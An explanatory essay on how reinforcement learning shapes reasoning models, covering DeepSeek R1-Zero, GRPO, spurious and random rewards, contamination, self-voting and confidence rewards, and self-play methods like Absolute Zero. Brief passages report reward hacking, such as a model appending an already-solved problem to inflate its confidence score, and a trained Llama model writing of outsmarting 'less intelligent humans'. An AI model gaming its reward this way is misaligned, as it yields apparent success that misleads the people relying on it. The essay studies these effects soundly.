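The tags don't guarantee that the model will think. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* trained models on open-ended requests such as writing tasks, using similar tags, a format reward and a reward model that scored the responses. Models trained only on such requests often went straight to an answer or thought only superficially first. Their answers also grew longer, since reward models tend to favour length. To counter this, the researchers mixed in mathematics and science problems. They also added a penalty that starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches its maximum at 2,048. R1-Zero needed no such penalty, presumably because long reasoning led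 to more right answers on its problems.

R1-Zero's thinking grew to thousands of tokens, while the part after it contained only the final answer. Adding an explanation there would not have increased the reward. DeepSeek suggests that the thinking mixed Chinese and English, which made it hard to read, because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. That explains why the model could use both, and the accuracy reward did not favor keeping to one.

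### What DeepSeek-R1 added

DeepSeek says it changed this style in R1 mainly for product reasons, because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like someone thinking in the first person. The company also warns that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

To make R1's cold-start examples, DeepSeek took R1-Zero's successful attempts at thousands of varied problems and used rules to filter out repetitive text and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then tidied up the reasoning, with an instruction to translate it into the language of the question. It also wrote the explanations that R1-Zero had left out. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the original reasoning, add no new steps, and avoid colloquial language in the solution.

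The examples therefore contain R1-Zero's reasoning in a style that people chose. For a later round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek guided the content of the thinking as well as its style on ordinary requests such as writing. It asked for short paragraphs and a natural tone, and for the thinking to begin with who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated.

DeepSeek also began to reward part of the thinking directly. During R1's reinforcement learning, it added a language-consistency reward:

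number of words in the target language / total number of words

The count covers only the thinking. If the model writes 2,000 words of thinking about an English question and 300 of them are Chinese, the reward is 0.85. This reward, unlike the format reward, depends on the words between the tags.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on the same cold-start data. The model's language stayed consistent with the reward, but without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, even though it had started from tidy examples. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores to make the output more readable.

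The lower programming scores could mean that switching languages sometimes helps the model reason, or that any extra goal takes some of the training away from accuracy. GRPO makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose all 16 rollouts for an easy problem are right and have the tags, but half are 98% in the target language and half are 100%. The accuracy and format rewards are then the same for every rollout, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns the 2-point difference in language into advantages of −1 and +1. The model then learns only to keep to one language from a problem that would otherwise have taught it nothing.

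## How much comes from these choices, and how much from the base model?

The base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text before it was trained with the problems, answers, template and format reward. Simple arithmetic shows that the rewards could have added little by comparison.

### What 5.3 million verdicts can carry

The accuracy reward marked each of the run's roughly 5.3 million rollouts right or wrong. Each mark holds at most one bit of information, so the marks held at most about 5.3 million bits in total, or about 670 kilobytes. The base model had been pretrained on about 2.8 million tokens for every mark.

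The true figure is lower, because a verdict holds a full bit only if right and wrong are equally likely. When a share p of rollouts is right, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 0.81 when a quarter are right and zero when all of them are. Many verdicts also overlap. All 16 verdicts on a four-option science question depend on one stored letter, and that letter holds only two bits. The format reward adds a second yes-or-no score for each rollout. This could double the total at most, and it adds almost nothing once every rollout has the tags.

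The rewards therefore can't have given the model anything like worked solutions. Late in training, a single reward covered thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the detail in those tokens had to come from the model.

Even a small amount of information can change a model's behavior a lot. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million, and one bit can determine whether a model writes its next ten thousand tokens in English or Chinese. If a model already has a useful habit but rarely shows it, it takes little information to make the habit common.

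The limit also doesn't count the information in the problems themselves. If R1-Zero's set had about 208,000 problems, as the length of the run implies, and they averaged 100 tokens (a guess), they totaled about 21 million tokens. That text held far more information than the verdicts. GRPO doesn't train the model to reproduce the problems, since it changes only the probability of the rollouts. But each problem affects which of the model's habits appear in a rollout, and therefore which ones the reward can strengthen.

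### What the base model had already read

The base model was trained on a great deal of written reasoning in mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't add such text on purpose. R1-Zero could therefore have learned some patterns from other companies' models without anyone at DeepSeek choosing to train it on examples of them.

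Self-reflection was one of the habits DeepSeek-V3-Base already had before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found it in the model's responses to competition problems. DeepSeek's own word counts are consistent with this, since reflective words became five to seven times as frequent during training and so must have occurred at the start.

The "aha moment" is therefore weak evidence that R1-Zero invented reflection. The model had probably already learned to stop and reconsider from text in which people, or other models, did the same. Reinforcement learning turned this from an occasional habit into a regular one, though nobody told the model which habit to choose.

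### Could the base model already solve the problems?

One way to separate new abilities from old ones is to give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

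Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, used this measure to compare trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and could solve a wider range of problems. On this view, training mostly helps a model find on the first try solutions it could already find given enough attempts.

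A trained model can fall behind its base model when both get many attempts, because training may concentrate on some solutions at the expense of others. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average score with one attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. If one success in 256 attempts is enough to solve a problem, the average falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

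*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) also found that GRPO taught little new mathematics. It made small models more reliable at carrying out the steps of a solution, but no better at planning one. The added reliability matters because such models often make mistakes in steps they can do. In one example, a model's chance of success depended heavily on whether the question used the word "unit" or "block", though the mathematics was the same.

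Lucky guesses weaken the pass@k comparison at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 256 random guesses per problem would get at least one right on about 23% of the problems. A base model can do better by narrowing the range, even without a valid solution.

Other researchers dispute the claim that training can't go beyond the base model. In ProRL, a 2025 project, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it could then solve some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that this limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards.

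Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one problem from AIME 2025, which asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y, each from −100 to 100, that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and (0, 0) is in both groups, so the answer is 117. Before training, the model got this right in 3.9% of attempts. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to only 10.2%. A language model then gave partial credit for five milestones in the known solution, and the success rate reached 92.2%.

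This large difference doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so by their measure it could already solve the problem. When Clay and colleagues trained the model to avoid the right answer before applying the rewards, neither reward restored any correct answers, although the model relearned some of the milestones.

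The milestones also came from a solution that somebody already had, which is the kind of guidance that DeepSeek avoided. Without it, the starting success rate matters more. A simpler experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how much. They rewarded four models for producing a particular film quotation, with these results:

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
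| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing, because it never happened to produce the quotation.

### Rewards that don't depend on the right answer

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, even a bad reward might sometimes work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They replaced the correct reference answers with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right, and measured the gain on MATH-500:

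| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding responses by coin toss, regardless of their content, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Training on a single problem produced about nine tenths. The answer to one problem contains only a few bits of information, so most of the gain can't have come from the answer key.

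These results depend heavily on the model and the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little with such rewards or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model came out.

The starting score is also open to doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model given an ordinary good prompt or a few worked examples. This is a fair demand, because Qwen's scores vary enormously with the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Much of the gain from the coin toss may have come from undoing the effect of a poor prompt.

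### Why a coin toss might help

*Spurious Rewards* suggests that random rewards can change a model's behavior because of clipping. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out over time, since each rollout is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. With ε = 0.2, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach it, since the limit would be 1.08. Random positive advantages can therefore strengthen common tokens more freely than rare ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

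For Qwen2.5-Math, this could mean reasoning in code, which the model does often and did more often when trained with spurious rewards. But reasoning in code can't be the only useful habit. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never used code. Correct rewards made a Qwen model use code less.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested the clipping explanation directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin toss. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without it, and runs with clipping sometimes got worse, so the gains don't seem to require clipping. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment,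 because the ordinary part averages out under random rewards, while a small but steady effect from clipping might not.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems or their answers in its training text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it correctly completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards led to lasting improvement on these, but random and incorrect rewards didn't.

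A model can complete a question without having memorized its answer, and if this model had memorized the answers, it is odd that it didn't give them before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internals for an explanation. As the model trained on incorrect rewards, it got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. We would expect this if it was learning to retrieve stored answers and losing some of its ability to model ordinary text. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both.

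The researchers then copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time. Copying from the layers up to about the 20th reproduced much of the accuracy gain, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of memorized answers and that later layers adapt to the result. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in these layers raised or lowered performance on contaminated tests.

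This is good evidence that retrieval happens, but it doesn't show that retrieval explains every gain. Yan and colleagues counted any question that went from wrong to right as leaked, so their leaked group may include questions the model learned to solve in some other way. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, a test they consider clean. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and they tentatively attribute this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had.

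Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more. Suppose n of G rollouts are right. With correct rewards, the right rollouts earn more than the group average by a combined total of

n(G − n)/G

A coin toss rewards some wrong rollouts and misses some right ones, and the researchers call the resulting loss "damage". If 8 of 16 rollouts are right, the average damage is 4. If 14 are right, it is only 1.75 and varies less. Random rewards therefore do less damage when the model is strong.

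The average damage equals the original signal, so on average nothing is left that favours right answers. The formula also gives the same damage for 2 right rollouts as for 14. Chen and colleagues avoid this by separating wrongly rewarded rollouts from wrongly unrewarded ones, and they show that the wrongly rewarded ones matter less in strong models. This helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not where their gains come from.

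Their experiments are better evidence. A Llama model trained on R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of coin-toss training without clipping, but soon collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains, even though it may be contaminated too, so contamination isn't enough to produce a gain. It could still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues say the models behind the successful Llama model were contaminated on MATH-500.

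### The problems matter even when the rewards are random

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on different sets of prompts. The model improved when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 varied chat requests, it improved very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. The choice of problems therefore mattered even though no reward depended on the answers.

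They explain this by what the model tends to write. On a narrow set of problems, random rewards keep strengthening its usual responses to that kind of problem, which helps if those responses are mostly good. On a broad set, they reinforce all sorts of behaviour, and the model becomes less certain of everything. (The narrow set also had a hundredth as many prompts, so repetition may have contributed.)

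The same training, with random rewards on mathematics problems, lowered OLMo 3's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 86% to about 32%, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%. The random rewards mainly affected mathematics, and whether they improved it depended on the model.

### Random rewards on random tokens

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the problems as well. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on strings of random tokens and decided each reward by coin toss. In one version, the random tokens replaced the question in a template that asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the other, the prompt consisted only of random tokens.

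The researchers also tried real questions, on grade-school mathematics and on unrelated subjects. They tested every trained model on 200 new arithmetic problems, on which the untrained model scored 20.5%. All the results below are for coin-toss rewards.

| What the model read in training | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
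|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Mathematics questions, shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Questions on other subjects, in the mathematics template | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens in the mathematics template | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With the template, random tokens produced some very large gains but a greater number of large losses, and the average score fell. Half of the runs with the template moved up or down by more than 10 points, while no run without it moved by as much as 10. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in large gains alone, four runs against none, could be.

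The two versions differed in how they chose the random tokens as well as in the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Mao and colleagues don't conclude that the instruction was enough to bring out the model's mathematics. The experiment does suggest that a template can determine which part of a model's behaviour training acts on, even when there is no problem to solve and the rewards are meaningless.

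The high scores also show how a small amount of information can have a large effect. Mao and colleagues prove that the coin tosses carried no information about which answers were right. But picking the best of 32 runs requires scoring them against the right answers. That choice carries at most five bits of information, yet it accounts for the difference between the average score of 17.5% and the best score of 68.5%.

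Some of the gain may come from better presentation of answers. The base models sometimes answered a question and then made up another one, and the scoring program could take its number from the answer to the made-up question. When the program followed a stricter rule about where to stop reading, an OLMo 3 model's score before any training rose from 15.5% to 53%. Training that only taught a model to stop after one answer could therefore look like a large improvement in mathematics.

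Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave broadly similar results. Qwen's final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with random tokens in the template, and from 43% to 51% with random tokens alone. Of the eight Llama runs with the template, one reached 64% and three collapsed. Each condition had only eight runs, so these results are less certain than those for OLMo 2.

### How pretraining changes what a reward can do

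Mao and colleagues also had access to OLMo 2 at different stages of pretraining, so they could keep the reward the same and change how much the model already knew. They gave each version 500 steps of reinforcement learning on grade-school arithmetic. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

| Stage of training | Starting score | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
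| After 34 billion tokens | Near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| After 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early in mid-training, which adds more carefully chosen text | 13.5% | About 85 | 26.8 |

The figure for correct rewards in mid-training comes from a separate, smaller set of runs. Training with the same correct answers barely improved the early model but improved the later one much more. Accuracy before training doesn't fully predict the improvement. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

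The coin-toss result is much less stable. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. In a small experiment, Mao and colleagues used correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones afterwards. All five runs improved greatly at some point, but two of them ended at 1% and 3%. Correct rewards evidently help a model keep a good habit as well as find it.

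These experiments leave the question of contamination unsettled. Wu and colleagues found no lasting gain from random rewards on new arithmetic problems, while Mao and colleagues sometimes found a large gain on problems they had also generated themselves. The two studies used different models, problems and training settings, and a model can be familiar with a kind of problem without having seen the particular example. Mao and colleagues count using this familiarity as an ability, which seems reasonable if the model can apply it to new numbers.

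### New information and selection

The reference answers gave R1-Zero information that a coin toss couldn't, but the amount depends on the subject. The answer to a well-posed mathematics problem can be worked out from the question given unlimited time, so strictly speaking it adds no information, though it still helps a model that can't yet work it out reliably. Many scientific facts, such as a substance's boiling point, can't be worked out by reasoning alone. Even so, the answer keys to 22,000 questions with four to eight options hold at most 66,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, so R1-Zero can't have learned much science from them.

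The problem texts contained more information than the answers, but they probably also worked mostly by selection. They determined which abilities the model practised, and the correct answers determined which attempts training reinforced. Selection can change a model a great deal when it has a skill it rarely uses, such as solving logic puzzles, but it can't do much when the model never succeeds.

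The template and the format reward were the same for every problem, so they contained no information about any particular answer. They specified a layout whose details were new, and made the model more likely to use what it had learned about reasoning and answering questions. The rest had to come from the text the base model was trained on.

None of these experiments trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with random rewards, so we can't measure how much of R1-Zero's performance came from these choices and how much from the base model. But random rewards are unlikely to have raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gains from random rewards mostly disappear on newer contests and often reverse if training continues, while R1-Zero kept improving over thousands of training steps. Most likely, the model learned nearly all of its individual reasoning techniques in pretraining, then learned when to use them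 and how long to keep reasoning by being rewarded for correct answers to well-chosen problems.

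## Can the human-written problems and answers be removed?

If R1-Zero learned most of its techniques in pretraining, the problems and answers may mainly have led it to use them. Something cheaper than a human-written problem set might then have the same effect. Since 2025, researchers have tried to train models without stored answers, without human-written problems, or without either. They want to save money, and they expect to run out of problems that are hard enough to teach a strong model but that people can still mark reliably.

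For open-ended requests, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* uses a reward model instead of stored answers. The researchers trained this model to match human preferences, so it replaces one kind of human judgement with another. The other methods take the reward from the model's own outputs, a program, or existing text.

### Replacing the answer key with a vote

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on test problems without their answers, using a vote among the model's own responses instead. The model writes 64 responses to each problem. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the reference answer. Half of the responses then receive rewards, 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the model as usual.

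With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on MATH-500 with the true answers did only slightly better than training with votes.

The starting scores exaggerate the gains. Liu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 69% on MATH-500 when given only the question, much higher than the starting score of 46.7%. Response lengths also suggest that part of the gain came from tidier answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's responses shortened from about 2,300 tokens to about 600, with a limit of 3,072, while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

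People still supply the problems and write the rules for extracting and matching answers, which are now used to count the votes. If the program doesn't recognize 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, it counts their votes separately, and a wrong answer can win with fewer votes than the two have combined.

### How a vote can be wrong and still useful

At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems. Yet Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". Take the lottery question from AIME, whose answer is 116, and suppose that 16 rollouts end like this:

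| Rollouts | Final answer | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 116 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | Eleven different wrong numbers | 0 | 0 |

The vote picks 115, which is wrong, but 11 of the 16 rewards are what the true answer would have given.

The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks. The untrained model got about 13% of its AIME attempts right, so a program that gave every rollout 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example, the five incorrect rewards also matter more than the eleven correct ones. The three rollouts ending in 115 get an advantage of +2.08, while the two correct rollouts get −0.48, the same as the eleven random misses, so training on this problem moves the model away from the right answer.

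The method works because of the problems on which the vote is right. If training only taught the model to give the answer that won the first vote on each problem, the AIME score would end near 37%, not far below the actual result. But in a run on AMC, an easier set of contest problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above its initial voting score. The model's votes improve as it improves, so it isn't limited to the answers that won at first.

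### How agreement reinforces a shared mistake

In the earlier example of the 1981 problem, the model was rewarded for not checking its solutions because the answer key was wrong. A vote can have the same effect without anyone writing a wrong key, because if most of the rollouts skip the check, their answer becomes the reference answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the share of the model's responses that end in the winning answer. If a round of training ran all the way to its optimum, with β as the penalty for drifting from the model at the start of that round, the new share would be

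p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a far heavier penalty than usual, a share of 75% would become 89% after one round and 96% after two. Real updates move the share in the same direction, but by less. As long as the same answer keeps winning, its share approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a vote can go wrong: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose by chance because the sample was small. Sampling more answers fixes only the second problem. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting also discards useful information. A vote of 9 to 7 and a vote of 16 to 0 produce the same reference answer, though the first is much more doubtful. *Tool Verification for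 Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with an outside tool, so that a common mistake doesn't win automatically and the reward depends partly on something other than the model's own answers.

### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did without a reference answer of any kind. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a response according to how confidently the model wrote it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If there are V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the score for that position is

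−(1/V) · Σ log(V·pⱼ)

and the reward is the average over the whole response. The score is zero when every token is equally likely and rises as the model rules more of them out. In a language with only two words, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, 90% and 10% would score 0.51, and 99% and 1% would score 1.61.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 7,500 human-written mathematics problems, using three different rewards. The scores, in per cent, were:

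| Reward | Grade-school mathematics | MATH-500 | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding confidence worked slightly less well than rewarding correct answers on mathematics, but much better on programming, which none of these models had practised. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it encourages reasoning the model can follow, because it scores every token and not just the ending. The trained models started to write explanations before their code. But some of the gain again comes from better presentation. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had produced mostly gibberish in the chat format went from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school mathematics.

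Intuitor removes the reference answers and the extraction and matching rules, and it has no format reward. People still choose the problems and the chat template. They also choose to count the model's confidence as success, which is a substantial assumption because a model can be confidently wrong.

A model can also learn to exploit the confidence score. When the researchers used a frozen copy of the original model for scoring, the trained model began adding an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answer at around step 100. This raised its confidence score, but its accuracy collapsed. The problem didn't occur when the scoring model was updated along with the model in training. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) still questions whether average confidence leads to lasting improvement, and proposes using the signal selectively.

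### How long self-made rewards keep working

He and colleagues compared five rewards of this kind on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, using the 17,000 problems from *DAPO*. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with correct answers on three sets of contest problems. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising, because the model repeated the same wrong answer to a problem more and more often.

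The rewards failed in different ways. With voting and Intuitor's confidence measure, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The researchers tuned four training settings for each reward, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Runs with the most stable settings they found lasted about 1,000 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

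The model was also trained separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only made the answer it preferred at the start more likely. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. This helps explain why the vote worked on AIME, which has only 30 problems. With so few, the model seems to memorize its answers without changing much otherwise. Even when trained on a set of 32 problems where nearly every vote was wrong, the model improved on AIME and AMC. The content of those answers can't have helped, so this gain resembles the ones from random rewards.

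A better starting model can also train for longer before failing. With voting as the reward, a Llama base model failed by step 40 and a small Qwen base model by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on R1's outputs remained stable throughout. In simulations, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that models with confident initial answers never collapsed. It attributes collapse to how training on one problem affects the others, but its predictions for real runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

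DeepSeek-V3-Base is far stronger than any of these base models, so it might have trained well beyond 1,000 steps without collapsing if voting had replaced the answer key. But R1-Zero's large problem set would have made collapse more likely, and nobody has tried the experiment.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Intuitor, removed both the problems and the answer key in *Absolute Zero*. One model proposes programming exercises and then tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter supplies the answers by running the code.

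Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. For a program that adds up the numbers in a list, the three types of task would look like this:

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must give | How the interpreter checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [2, 3] | The output, 5 | Compares it with the real output |
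| Abduction | The program and the output 5 | An input that gives 5 | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, with a short description | The program | Runs the proposed program on hidden examples |

In abduction, any input that produces the required output is correct, so [1, 4] would be as good as [2, 3]. For induction, the model writes the description as well as the inputs, because infinitely many programs fit any set of examples.

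The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the method could have started without it. Before training, the base model wrote an initial set of exercises. After that, each time it wrote a new exercise, its prompt included a few earlier ones and an instruction to make something different.

The proposer's reward for an exercise is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or 0 when s is 0 or 1. The reward is 0.875 for an exercise that the solver gets right in one attempt out of eight, and 0.5 for one it gets right half the time. The formula favours the hardest exercises that the solver can still sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards moderate difficulty most.

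### What Absolute Zero achieved

The best-known result is that the finished 7-billion-parameter model beat models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. It started from a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code, however, and the strongest rival didn't. Comparing models from the same starting point gives a different ranking:

| Model | Started from | Human-written problems | Code average | Mathematics average | Overall |
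|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the same base model, did better than Absolute Zero, mostly on mathematics. But Absolute Zero came close without practising any mathematics problems, and raised the base model's mathematics average by 10.9 points. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests similar to the training exercises, the two larger coding models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off. These results are encouraging, but the runs were far too short to show what would happen over thousands of steps.

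### What people still decided in Absolute Zero

People chose Python, the three types of task and the prompts for proposing and solving each type. They also set the rules for a valid exercise. Its program had to run without an error, return something, avoid a list of forbidden packages and give the same output when run twice, which ruled out programs that involve chance.

The model had to use DeepSeek's "think" and "answer" tags. A correct response scored 1, a wrong one in the right layout scored −0.5, and one with a layout error scored −1. The right layout therefore added 0.5 and the right answer added another 1.5, three times as much, whereas R1-Zero's two rewards probably counted equally.

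When the researchers removed parts of the method, the overall score of 46.8 fell as follows:

| Change | Overall score |
|---|---|
| The model proposes exercises but isn't trained to propose better ones | 45.4 |
| The proposer doesn't see earlier exercises | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

Training the proposer, the most novel part of the method, added 1.4 points, while using three types of task instead of one added 3.5. The task types that people chose seem to have mattered more than the model's growing skill at inventing tasks, though each figure comes from a single small comparison.

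The exercises also drew on what people had written. The model proposed string puzzles, standard algorithms and a program for finding a triangle's area with Heron's formula, all of which it had presumably seen in pretraining. Nobody selected the individual problems, but they were still mostly the kinds that people set one another.

The researchers don't claim that the method makes human oversight unnecessary. A Llama model trained this way wrote in one response that its aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans".

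### Self-play without an interpreter

R-Zero, another method from 2025, removes the interpreter as well. One model, the challenger, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer becomes the reference answer. According to He and colleagues, the challenger gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and loses reward for repetitive problems.

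A problem that splits the solver's votes gives GRPO a strong training signal, but a split vote is a less reliable answer key than a nearly unanimous one. The challenger therefore tends to generate problems whose answer keys are doubtful. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter computes the answers, so they are as reliable for hard exercises as for easy ones.

R-Zero's constant supply of new problems might delay the collapse seen in voting on a fixed set of problems, or speed it up, since larger sets collapsed sooner than small ones. He and colleagues didn't train R-Zero, so their experiments don't settle this.

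### Problems made by a program

A procedural generator is a program that makes problems from a pattern. In Countdown, a simple example, the player combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can make a puzzle by combining random numbers in a random way and using the result as the target, which guarantees a solution. To check an answer, it confirms that the player's expression equals the target and uses the right numbers, so it doesn't need a stored solution and accepts any that works.

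The same method works for integration. Finding a function whose slope is ln x takes some skill, but checking the answer x·ln x − x only requires comparing its slope with ln x at a few points. In both cases, checking is much easier than solving, so the reward stays reliable when the problems become hard.

DeepSeek already used this approach for some of its logic problems, including the 24 game, which is similar to Countdown. Training on generated puzzles can also improve a model's performance in other subjects, as training on knights-and-knaves puzzles did in mathematics.

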